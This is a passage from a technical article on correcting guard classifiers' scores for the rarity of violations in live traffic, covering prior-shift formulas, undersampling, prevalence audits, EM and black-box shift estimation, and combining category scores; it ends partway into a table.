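At a prevalence of 0.1%, every score from 0 to 0.99 is corrected to below 10%, and most of the useful differences lie between 0.99 and 0.9999. An operator should therefore store logits, or at least many decimal places. Rounded to two decimals, 0.996 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, although their live probabilities are 20% and 91%. A score of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so it stays at 1 whatever the prevalence. The formula therefore cannot correct the scores of exactly 1 that isotonic regression produces, or those from reasoning models whose verdict probabilities round to 1.

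The corrected scores can be read as probabilities, so the operator can set thresholds according to how harmful missed violations and false alarms are, and can compare one category with another. Because the correction is strictly increasing, it keeps messages in the same order, and the same messages are flagged if the threshold is corrected too.

The corrected score is only as accurate as the estimate of live prevalence, which the next section covers. If the true prevalence is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, all the odds double, and a score of 0.99 means a 17% chance of a violation instead of 9%.

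### Origins and assumptions

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the rule as a theorem about changed base rates. If p is the correct probability at base rate b, the correct probability at base rate b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This is the odds formula written in terms of probabilities. Elkan needed it for a different problem, rebalancing a training set so that a learner with a fixed threshold of 0.5 behaves as if it had another threshold. For example, keeping a ninth of the negatives imitates a threshold of 0.1. Elkan advised against rebalancing for the decision trees and Bayesian classifiers of the time, because it barely changed what they learned. He recommended training on the original data and applying the desired threshold to the resulting probabilities.

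Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave the version for any number of classes, which they already called well known. Multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

new probability of class i = (new share_i / old share_i) × old probability_i / (the same product summed over all classes)

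Their main contribution was a way to estimate the new shares from unlabelled data. They also tested the correction using the true shares. A neural network trained on two equally common artificial classes classified 90.1% of cases correctly when one class made up only 10% of the test data. The correction raised this to 94.0%. It left accuracy at 87.0% when the test data were balanced like the training data, as it should. However, a drop from 50% to 10% is mild for content moderation, and accuracy is a weak measure of performance on rare classes.

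Prior shift is a plausible assumption when the class causes the features. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give the example of diseases and symptoms. In a pandemic, many more people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. A guard classifier can't rely on this assumption in the same way, because attackers may change their wording when they become more or less active.

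Even with stable traffic, the training set may break the assumption. Saerens and colleagues point out that the formula requires developers to choose training examples by their label alone, not by their content. Developers of guard classifiers routinely break this requirement by adding hard negatives, which are benign messages that resemble violations. Suppose hard negatives make up half of the benign training messages but only 1% of benign live traffic. They are then 50 times rarer among benign messages in live traffic than in training, so for a message that looks like one, the correct odds of a violation are 50 times higher than the formula gives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a score of 0.99 would then mean an 83% chance of a violation, not the 9% the formula gives. For ordinary small talk the error goes the other way, and the formula's odds are about twice as high as they should be.

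### When developers discard negatives

Banks faced this problem early because fraud is rare and they have far more legitimate transactions than they need for training. A common remedy is undersampling, which keeps all the frauds and a random share β of the legitimate transactions. *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, 2015) uses 284,807 card transactions from two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.172%) were fraudulent. Balancing the classes means keeping one in 578 legitimate transactions, so β is 0.00173.

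To see what this does to a score, take n similar transactions, a fraction p of them fraudulent. Undersampling leaves pn frauds and β(1−p)n legitimate transactions. A model that learns this mix correctly gives the score

s = p / (p + β(1−p))

which is the form in which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, present the effect. Multiplying out gives sp + βs − βsp = p. Collecting the terms with p gives βs = p(βs − s + 1), and so

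p = βs / (βs − s + 1)

This multiplies the training odds by β, so c equals ln β. Dal Pozzolo's thesis shows that the formulas of Elkan and of Saerens and colleagues reduce to the same expression. Counting each violation w times in training has the same effect as keeping 1/w of the negatives. In the earlier example with w = 10, the correction turns the score of 9.2% back into the true 1%.

The undersampling formula is practical because the developer chose β and so knows it exactly. But the formula only restores the share of violations in the original pool. That share is close to what a bank needs if its pool was two days of real transactions. A guard developer who started from synthetic prompts and public benchmarks has no such pool of real data, and needs the general formula with an estimate of how common violations are in live traffic.

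**Probability quality.** Dal Pozzolo tested the correction on 17 public datasets, in which the rare class made up 2% to 19% of items, with three learning methods and several values of β. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The table gives the sum of each model's ranks across all datasets and values of β, and a lower sum means better probabilities.

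| Learning method | All data | Undersampled, uncorrected | Undersampled, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 19,810 | 29,449 | 20,402 |
| Random forest | 18,336 | 28,747 | 22,577 |
| Support vector machine | 17,139 | 23,161 | 19,100 |

The correction helped every method. Training on all the data still gave better results than the corrected models, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the card transactions, corrected scores were also generally better than uncorrected ones, and skipping the correction did more harm when undersampling was stronger.

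The correction does not affect ranking, so this comparison is between training on all the data and training on the undersampled set. Across the public datasets, undersampling slightly improved the ranking for LogitBoost and the support vector machine and worsened it for the random forest, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the card transactions, undersampling raised the median AUROC.

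Dal Pozzolo measured decisions by the geometric mean of recall and the share of negatives correctly passed. Corrected and uncorrected scores gave identical results because the experiment also applied the correction to the threshold. This match follows from the algebra, so it isn't independent evidence for the correction. On the card data, a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scores becomes 0.0017 on the corrected ones, so a threshold that seemed neutral was flagging any transaction with more than a 0.17% chance of fraud.

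Undersampling sometimes improves ranking, even though it discards information, because s rises steeply with p near p = 0. A small difference in p there becomes a difference 1/β times as large in s, so the model can order low-risk items more easily, provided that the smaller training set doesn't add too much noise. In one artificial task where this condition held for 89% of test points, undersampling raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities at those points from 0.30 to 0.75.

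The same curve squeezes scores together at the top of the scale. With β = 0.00173, every item with a true probability between 4% and 100% gets a score between 0.96 and 1. Most messages that a guard's operator would block or send to review fall in that range. Dal Pozzolo concludes that a perfectly balanced training set should not be the default, and that the best degree of undersampling depends on the data and the learning method.

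Some developers apply Platt scaling to the undersampled model's scores instead of using the formula. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* reports that this popular method has limitations. The exact correction adds a constant to the logit, so Platt scaling can reproduce it if the input is the logit, but if the input is the score itself, no choice of Platt scaling's two constants gives the right curve.

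### Why separate corrections fail for several categories

The assumption behind the formula can fail if we apply the formula to each category separately, using only that category's prevalence. For example, the negatives for fraud are all messages that are not fraud, including privacy violations, so their make-up changes if harmless messages become more common relative to privacy violations.

Suppose a guard has these two categories and, for simplicity, no message belongs to both. Its training data are one third harmless, one third fraud and one third privacy violations. Live traffic is 99.8% harmless, with 0.1% in each category. Two messages each get a fraud score of 0.5. Message A is almost certainly either fraud or a privacy violation, while message B is either fraud or harmless.

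| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities under the training mix: | | |
| harmless | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| fraud | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| privacy violation | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| Live probability of fraud, separate correction | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Live probability of fraud, correct value | 25% | 0.1% |

The separate correction moves the prior odds of fraud from 1/2 to 1/999 and gives both messages the same fraud probability. The correct calculation multiplies the harmless probability by 2.994 (99.8% divided by one third) and each of the others by 0.003, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives message A a 50% probability of being harmless, 25% of being fraud and 25% of being a privacy violation. Message B is almost certainly harmless. The separate correction gives twice the correct fraud probability for B and less than a hundredth of it for A. No formula that uses only the fraud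 score can be right for both messages, because they have the same fraud score.

The fraud correction can also be wrong when the fraud rate has not changed. Suppose privacy violations rise to 1% of live traffic and fraud stays at 0.1%. The correct probability that message A is fraud falls from 25% to 8%, because a privacy violation is now the more likely explanation, but the separate correction still gives 0.2%.

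*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes the general form of this problem. Its method divides each class into hidden subclasses and assumes that the data change only because the subclasses' shares change. Here, "harmless" and "privacy violation" are subclasses of "not fraud", and they have the advantage of being known.

### Correcting label combinations

The remedy is to treat each combination of labels, including no labels, as one class and apply the formula of Saerens and colleagues to all the classes. With two categories, fraud and privacy, the classes are "none", "fraud only", "privacy only" and "both". The corrected probability of fraud is the sum of the corrected probabilities of "fraud only" and "both".

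This takes a lot of data. Fourteen categories allow 16,384 combinations. Most will never occur, but the operator needs a training share and a live share for each one that does. If violations make up 0.1% of traffic and a given combination makes up 1% of violations, a random sample needs about ten million messages to include 100 examples of it. The operator cannot correct for a combination that is missing from the training data, because its training share is zero. The correction also requires a probability for each combination. A model with 14 separate outputs gives only one probability per category, and multiplying them does not give reliable probabilities for combinations when categories overlap.

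An operator can merge rare combinations into a few broader classes, but this assumes that the mix within each class is stable. If the mix among violations is the same in training and in live traffic, a much simpler correction is exact. The fraud probability equals P(violation) × P(fraud given violation), the form in which generative guards already supply it, and the operator corrects only the first factor, using the overall prevalence of violations. For message A, this lowers the probability of a violation from 0.999 to 0.50. Fraud accounts for half of that, which gives the correct 25%. However, the mix among violations will rarely match live traffic if developers deliberately balanced the categories in the training set.

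The right correction also depends on how the guard was trained. Because of the masking in its training, Iris's fraud output mostly separates fraud from harmless messages. To the extent that an output compares only those two groups, an operator can correct its odds using their shares alone, even if the share of privacy violations also changes. For message A, the odds of fraud against harmless fall from 500 to 0.5, as do the odds of a privacy violation against harmless. The probability of fraud is then 0.5/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 25% again. The training shares must come from the records that counted in training that output, not from the whole dataset. Because Iris also learned from soft targets, this method could only be approximate for it.

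### Why the input has to be calibrated first

Elkan stresses that the theorem is about true probabilities and does not cover how a classifier estimates them. Adding a constant to the logit leaves any existing error in place. An error that is almost invisible on a balanced test set may be very large after the correction.

Suppose a guard is overconfident, with logits twice as large as they should be. When it outputs 0.999, the correct probability under the training mix is 0.969, so a test on balanced data would show a gap of only three percentage points. At a live prevalence of 0.1%, the formula turns 0.999 into 0.50, but the correct probability is 0.03.

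Scores near 1 are hard to check. Among 1,000 messages whose correct probability is 0.999, one is benign on average, and among 1,000 at 0.99, ten are. Distinguishing the two takes thousands of high-scoring messages and nearly perfect labels. Labelling errors also limit the scores a model can learn. If annotators mislabel 1% of plain violations as benign, the score that best fits the labels for a plain violation is 0.99, and the formula reduces it to 9% at a prevalence of 0.1%, even though the message is certainly a violation. The jury's labels for Iris are far less accurate than scores this high would require.

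Calibration under the training mix comes before the adjustment to live prevalence. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyses this procedure, in which the operator recalibrates on plentiful labelled data from the original mix, then adjusts for the new class shares with a small labelled sample from the new one. To make the paper's error bound a hundred times smaller, this procedure needs about a hundred times as many labels from the new traffic, while recalibrating on that traffic from scratch needs about a thousand times as many. The advantage depends on pure prior shift, meaning that only the class shares change and the messages within each class stay alike. If the benign messages in the calibration data differ from those in live traffic, extra labels from the original mix won't correct the difference.

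### Refitting only the intercept

Intercept-only recalibration adds a constant to every logit, as the formula does, but estimates the constant from a labelled sample of live traffic. It is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the constant so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases in the sample.

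If the scores are calibrated and prior shift holds, this should give roughly the same c as the formula, because correct probabilities average to the prevalence. Comparing the two values therefore checks both assumptions. If the formula produces scores that average 0.4% on traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, either the original scores were miscalibrated or something other than prevalence has changed.

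Unlike the formula, a refitted constant corrects errors that affect all messages equally, such as logits that are all 2 too high. But a single constant cannot correct errors that vary with the score, and when violations are rare, the many low scores can dominate the fit.

In the earlier example, a million messages contain 400 violations, with 300 among the 1,000 high-scoring messages and 100 among the other 999,000. If the formula gives the high group a correct score of 0.3 and the low group 0.001, which is ten times too high, the scores add up to about 1,300 expected violations instead of 400. Refitting the intercept corrects the total by lowering every logit, but this also lowers the high group's scores, which matter for decisions, from the correct 0.3 to 0.11.

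A separate intercept for each category doesn't solve the two-category problem either. It would make the fraud scores right on average but still give messages A and B the same probability.

Labels are also a constraint, because a random sample of 10,000 messages contains only about ten violations at a prevalence of 0.1%. Chance could easily make that seven or thirteen, which would move c by about 0.3 and the odds by about a third. The formula is better when the operator has a good estimate of prevalence from elsewhere and trusts that the scores are calibrated on the training mix. Refitting makes more sense once a live sample contains enough violations, say a hundred, to keep the random error in the odds to around 10%.

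Li and colleagues also tested such a correction in a system that makes automatic decisions. They applied models that predict death within two years to 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died. The system released a patient without human review if it could rule out death within two years at a chosen confidence level. With the clinical model's original scores, it sent every patient to review. After an intercept correction, it sent only 42.5% to review, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The system's set of possible outcomes included the true one for 91.7% of all patients before the correction and 91.0% after, so checking only that overall figure would have missed the problem. The correction made almost no difference for a second model, which was based on features of medical images.

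The cohort is small, and an event rate of 23% is far from rare, but the same mechanism applies to guard classifiers. Lowering every score without moving the cutoff for automatic approval lets more messages through unseen, including violations. Operators should therefore count the violations below the cutoff before and after a correction, using labelled messages not used to fit it. Li and colleagues used separate groups of patients to fit the correction, set the thresholds and evaluate the result, which left an average of only seven deaths for setting the thresholds. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each of the three groups would need about 7,000 randomly chosen messages to include even seven violations.

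## Estimating how common violations are in live traffic

The correction for rarity needs an estimate of how common violations are in live traffic. An operator can get one by labelling a sample of traffic, or by inferring it from the classifier's scores without labels.

### Published rates

The best-known figures for language model traffic date from 2022, when Markov and colleagues reported self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. A random sample elsewhere in the same paper gives about twice those rates, 0.09% and 0.03%. Chance could explain the difference, because 0.09% is only five or six messages if these figures come from the three rounds of about 2,000 messages that the paper describes. In that sample, 3.4% of messages fell into at least one of eight categories, and sexual content was the most common at 1.49%. A prevalence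 of 0.1% is therefore plausible for a single category but may be far too low for all categories together.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives more recent estimates:

| Possible sign of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.03% | 0.15% |

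OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly because the events are so rare. The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. The rate of suicidal signs per user is three times the rate per message, even though the user figure counts only explicit signs and the message figure includes implicit ones. A guard that scores single messages needs the rate per message. These figures also measure distress, and a person who mentions suicidal thoughts has usually not violated any policy. Published figures can tell an operator roughly what to expect, but they don't replace measuring its own traffic under its own policy.

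### Why training data gives the wrong rate

Developers who collect training examples from live traffic often have thousands of labelled messages already, and may be tempted to read prevalence off them. Markov and colleagues' method shows why this fails. They drew a large random batch of messages, scored it with their current model, and chose messages to label through three parallel streams:

- a random selection from the whole batch
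- a random selection from the messages that scored above a threshold for some category
- the messages with a category score closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain

They then reweighted the selection by metadata, with weights proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a source with 100 times as many messages as another would count only ten times as much.

This kind of selective labelling, called active learning, worked well for training. In each round of an experiment, the researchers scored 500,000 messages and picked about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the actively selected messages had at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of randomly selected ones. After three rounds, the model trained on the actively selected messages detected every category better.

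Reading the 40% as prevalence would overstate it by a factor of twelve. Dividing by twelve would not correct the figures for single categories, because the gain ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for threatening hate. The operator can recover prevalence from such data only if it recorded each message's probability of selection. The random stream alone gives an unbiased estimate, provided that the operator stores it separately and does not reweight it by metadata.

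### Auditing a sample of traffic

The simplest measurement is a random audit, in which reviewers label randomly chosen messages and the operator divides the number of violations by the number of messages labeled. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures violating videos, Liu (2019) says that keeping the relative error within 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels. This is because the standard error of a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so 100 violations have a standard error of 10 and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20. At a prevalence of 0.04%, finding 100 violations takes about 250,000 labels, as calculated earlier.

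Operators can save labels by sampling high-scoring messages more densely and then correcting for this. Each labelled message gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection, so a message chosen with probability 1/200 stands for 200 messages. Here is an example with a million messages:

| Score band | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
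| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Middle | 49,000 | 4,900 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Low | 950,000 | 4,750 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,650 | | 308 | 380 |

The estimated prevalence is 380 in a million, or 0.038%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 308 out of 10,650, or 2.9%. A purely random audit of the same size would probably have found about four violations.

The estimate for the low band is still uncertain, because finding no violations among n labelled messages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. The low band could therefore contain as many as 600 violations. A single violation in its labelled sample would have raised the overall estimate from 380 to 580. The guard's scores reduce the labelling needed to count the violations it recognises, but estimating how many it misses requires labelling messages in the low band.

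Liu shows that the error is smallest when each band's sampling rate is proportional to the square root of its violation rate, so a band with 100 times the violation rate should be sampled at ten times the rate. If past data give a low band an estimated violation rate of zero, this rule would never sample it again. Liu's safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, at random from all traffic. With a share of 20%, no message can count more than five times as much as it would in a random audit of the same size. Liu also warns that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when a band contains few violations, and found that the stratified Wilson interval worked better on YouTube.

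Pinterest has run a similar system daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of views that are of violating content. They sample posts in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

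The risk score doesn't have to be calibrated or even very good. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at separating violations from other content. The confidence interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. Relying too heavily on the score widens the interval more. When they used its fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts then carried very large weights.

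### Errors by the labeller

Both kinds of audit assume correct labels. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues calculate how its mistakes affect the estimate. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of benign items as violations, about half of the items it marks are benign. Missed violations affect the estimate much less, since 90% recall lowers it by only a tenth.

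In the audit of 250,000 messages with 100 violations, the same labeller would wrongly flag about 250 benign messages. The estimate would be about three and a half times the true rate, even though the labeller classifies 99.9% of benign messages correctly. Correcting this error takes little work because there are only about 350 positives for experts to recheck. When a sudden rise sets off an alert, Pinterest sends experts the positives that most influence the estimate.

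Operators who know the labeller's error rates can also correct the estimate with the formula below. Dobi and colleagues recommend this correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the audit sample, because a convenient test set may contain easier items.

### When reviewers label only flagged messages

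Many operators have labels only for the messages their guard flagged. If the guard in the example flags only the high band, reviewers find 300 violations and never see the rest. The flagged messages don't show how many violations the guard missed, so the operator can't calculate recall from them. If attackers learn to write requests that score lower, the number of flagged violations can fall while the true number rises.

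Banks have a similar problem with fraud alerts. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), investigators have time to check only a limited number of alerts. The bank learns about other frauds only when customers report them, often days later, and some customers rarely check their statements. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real system. Only 1% of affected cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were within a week to ten days.

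*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period", and cites earlier work by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues on the need to manage alert feedback and delayed labels carefully. One way to do so is to train a separate classifier on each. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) trains one on investigators' verdicts on recent alerts and another on the delayed labels, then takes a weighted average of their scores. The verdicts help the system keep up with new kinds of fraud.

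The operator of a guard classifier may never learn which unflagged messages were violations. A user who has obtained instructions for malware has no reason to report it, unlike a cardholder who notices a fraudulent payment. Even where users do report violations, the reports are a weak guide to prevalence. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. An operator therefore has to have some unflagged messages reviewed, chosen at random with known probabilities.

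A backlog of reviews can bias even a well-designed sample. If violations take longer to confirm than benign items, an operator who ignores unfinished reviews will underestimate prevalence. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing. If reviewers take the highest scores first, the operator should also calculate the violation rate in each score band from that band's finished reviews, then average the rates, weighting each by its band's share of traffic.

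### Working backwards from the flag rate

An operator who knows the guard's recall R and false-positive rate F can estimate prevalence without labelling live traffic. The flag rate is πR + (1−π)F, and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

Dobi and colleagues use the same formula for labelling errors, with the labeller in place of the guard, and trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening.

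The formula works well when violations are common and badly when they are rare. Take the guard from the first example, with a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a live prevalence of 0.1%. It flags 1.089% of traffic. The operator knows this figure exactly but has to estimate F from a test:

| F according to the test | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

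A test on 10,000 benign messages has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so errors of this size are common. Reducing the standard error of π to a tenth of π would take about 1.25 million benign messages. A random audit would achieve the same precision with 100,000 labels, so at this threshold the shortcut needs more messages than the direct measurement. Errors in recall matter far less, since assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

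A stricter threshold reduces the number of benign messages needed, and the operator can use one for the estimate without changing the threshold for review. If it reduces F to 0.01% and recall to 50%, about 40,000 benign messages are enough for the same precision, provided the recall figure is accurate. The benign messages must come from live traffic, because a benchmark with many hard negatives gives too high an F, which makes the estimate too low or even negative.

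### The EM algorithm

The flag rate ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold. Saerens and colleagues' method for estimating new class shares uses every score. It applies the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general technique for estimating quantities from incomplete data, which here works as follows:

1. Take the share of violations in training as the first guess.
2. Correct every score in a batch of live traffic as if the current guess were the true prevalence.
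3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a guard trained on equal numbers of violations and benign messages gives only two scores. It gives 0.9 to 90% of violations and 10% of benign messages, and 0.1 to the rest, so the scores are calibrated for the training mix. If 10% of live messages are violations, 18% of traffic scores 0.9. The prevalence estimate starts at 50%, the training value, and is then updated to the average score, 24%. Correcting the scores for a prevalence of 24% lowers their average to 16%, which becomes the next estimate. Repeating the correction gives 13%, then 12%, and the estimates converge to the true value of 10%.

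With only two scores, EM gives the same answer as the flag-rate formula, except that it stops at zero when the formula would go negative. It is also just as sensitive to changes in how often benign messages score high. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the share of benign messages scoring 0.9 rises from 10% in training to 11% in live traffic, EM estimates a prevalence of 1.3%, thirteen times the true value. If that share falls to 9% instead, the estimate is zero. A guard with finer scores gives EM more information, but EM still counts any unexpected excess of high scores as violations.

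### Black-box shift estimation and the role of calibration

Black-box shift estimation, introduced by Lipton and colleagues in 2018, extends the flag-rate formula to any number of classes. The operator first runs the classifier on labelled data set aside from training and builds a table C, in which the entry C_ij is the share of items that the classifier assigns to class i and that truly belong to class j. The operator then measures μ_i, the share of live items that the classifier assigns to class i, and solves

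w = C⁻¹μ

Each w_j is the live share of class j divided by its training share. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because C already records the classifier's mistakes. With two classes, safe and unsafe, the calculation is equivalent to the flag-rate formula, so it fails in the same way when violations are rare. The standard procedure sets any negative w_j to zero.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) compared the two approaches on images in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. They artificially changed the class shares of the test data, which left the mix of images within each class the same. The table shows the median squared error in the estimated ratios w for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with 8,000 images and the strongest shift. The black-box figures are for the version that uses the classifier's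 probabilities rather than its verdicts.

| Calibration before estimating | EM | Black-box shift estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a separate constant for each class, and with two classes it is the same as Platt scaling. Without this scaling, EM was much worse than the alternative, but with it EM was the most accurate method in most of the tests. A regularised version of black-box shift estimation did better in some tests with 100 classes and mild shifts.

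Alexandari and colleagues also started EM from the average calibrated score on data held out from training, rather than from the share of violations among training labels. They proved that when nothing has changed, EM returns the original shares only if it starts from this average. They also proved that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM can't get stuck at an answer that is only locally best.

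These results are weaker evidence about rare violations than they appear. If a class makes up 10% of training and 0.04% of live traffic, its true ratio is 0.004. An estimate twice as high has a squared error of 0.000016, far below the best figure in the table, yet it would double the odds in every corrected score. Live traffic also will not satisfy the assumption of pure prior shift exactly, as the simulated shifts do.

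Researchers have since proposed several improvements, though none of them removes this difficulty:

- Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, start by counting the classes of the most confident predictions, then work through the less confident ones, updating the class shares after each item. Their method beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. It assumes that the most confident predictions are almost all correct, which is doubtful where most high-scoring messages are false alarms.
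- Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapted EM to streams, so that the estimate changes with each new item. They found a trade-off between how fast the estimate adapts and how precise it is.
- Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, used such ratios to estimate how well calibrated a model is on new data. The regularised black-box method worked best for that purpose, so the best choice of estimator may depend on its use.

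### Models without a training prior

EM needs a starting share, and some models don't have one. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied typed decision models, which take an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The user makes up the options, so the task has no training set and no known share of each class. An operator has the same problem when using a general-purpose language model as a guard, or a guard whose developer has not published the training mix.

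Iqbal and colleagues replaced the missing share with an "implicit prior", the model's average prediction over a set of development examples, which requires no labels. If the model is calibrated on those examples, this average equals the true class shares; otherwise, it includes the model's bias. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts, three typed decision models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up only 31% of the examples. The implicit prior was still a better starting point for EM than the true shares, which made calibration on this dataset worse than no correction because they didn't match the models' biased predictions.

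To simulate changes in prevalence, the researchers drew random class shares centred on those of the training data and resampled the test items to match. The main test used 50 sets of shares on each of five datasets. For Jev, a commercial typed decision model, EM with the implicit prior reduced the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on HateXplain. The changes on the other three datasets were not statistically significant. EM can't raise a probability of zero. Jev rounds to two decimals and gave the correct answer a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test items, depending on the dataset.

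Using labelled examples reduced calibration error far more than label-free EM alone. In a separate set of 200 simulated shifts on HateXplain, Jev's average calibration error was 0.271 without correction and 0.254 with label-free EM. It fell to 0.071 when the researchers fitted bias-corrected temperature scaling on labelled examples and applied it before EM. Most of this gain came from correcting miscalibration that Jev already had before the class shares changed.

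None of the five tasks is a guard task. Two concern requests to digital assistants, one classifies questions, and one covers financial news. HateXplain comes closest, but its classes are all common. Its development set has 1,921 labelled posts, about 590 of them hate speech. At the rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found, a random sample of that size would probably contain one example or none, so an operator who wants the benefit of labelled recalibration has to find examples using the guard's own scores and record the sampling weights.

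## Combining category scores into one score

After correcting for prevalence, the operator of a guard like Iris still has 14 scores per message and one decision to make. Some operators also have several scores for the same category, for example because they run two guards that score messages for fraud. Combining scores for different categories and pooling scores for the same category are separate problems, and a formula that suits one usually gives wrong answers for the other.

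Suppose two scores are both 0.3. If one is for fraud and the other for self-harm, the operator wants the any-violation probability, the probability that the message violates at least one category. This can't be less than 0.3. If both are fraud scores from different guards, the operator wants a better estimate of a single probability. That estimate could be 0.3 if the second guard duplicates the first, or above 0.99 if the two guards rely on independent evidence. A low fraud score from the second guard would be a reason to doubt the first guard's score, but a low self-harm score is no evidence against fraud.

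### Bounds and independence

Let p₁ to p_m be the probabilities that a message violates each of m categories. The probability that it violates one or more categories is at least the largest of these and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum is higher).

Take 100 messages that each have a probability of 0.3 in three categories, so that about 30 of them violate each category. If the same 30 messages violate all three, the any-violation probability is 0.3. If no message violates more than one category, 90 messages are violations and the probability is 0.9. If the violations are independent, the probability that a message violates nothing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, which leaves 0.657. The general formula is

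P(any violation) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_m)

Where the combined probability falls between the bounds depends on what is uncertain about the message. A story about a bank robbery may be harmless fiction or a disguised request for a plan. None of the categories apply if it is fiction, so they tend to apply together or not at all, and the largest probability is about right. In other cases, the message is clearly harmful and only the category is uncertain. Message A in the earlier example was almost certainly either fraud or a privacy violation, with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499 under the training mix. The sum, 0.999, is correct for this message, while the independence formula gives 0.75 and the maximum gives 0.5.

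*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of dependence that people often confuse. Labels are marginally dependent if they are correlated across all the data, and conditionally dependent if they are still related once the item's content is known. Neither kind implies the other, and the independence formula requires only conditional independence. For example, fraud and illegal activities may be strongly correlated across traffic because small talk contains neither, but the formula could still be right for each message.

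Labels can also be dependent within each item yet uncorrelated across all items. In one of their examples, half of the items have either both labels or neither, and the other half have exactly one. Each label has a probability of 0.5 for every item, and the two labels are uncorrelated across all items. The probability of any violation is 0.5 for items in the first half and 1 for items in the second. The independence formula gives 0.75 for every item, which is correct on average but wrong for each one. An operator therefore can't justify the formula by checking that categories are uncorrelated in the traffic.

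The number of labels per violating message helps show how far off the sum is. Calibrated category scores add up, on average, to the number of labels per message, so their sum overstates the any-violation probability by a factor equal to the number of labels per violating message. In the *ShieldGemma* test set, 1,829 violating items carry 1,987 labels, or 1.09 each, so the sum would be about 9% too high. Overlap is more common in GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations that Mo, Wen and colleagues built from nine existing datasets (*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, 2026). In GuardZoo, 35% of unsafe examples fall into more than one of the 15 categories, so the sum would be at least 35% too high on average.

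### How the simple rules behave

| Category scores | Average | Maximum | Independence formula | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
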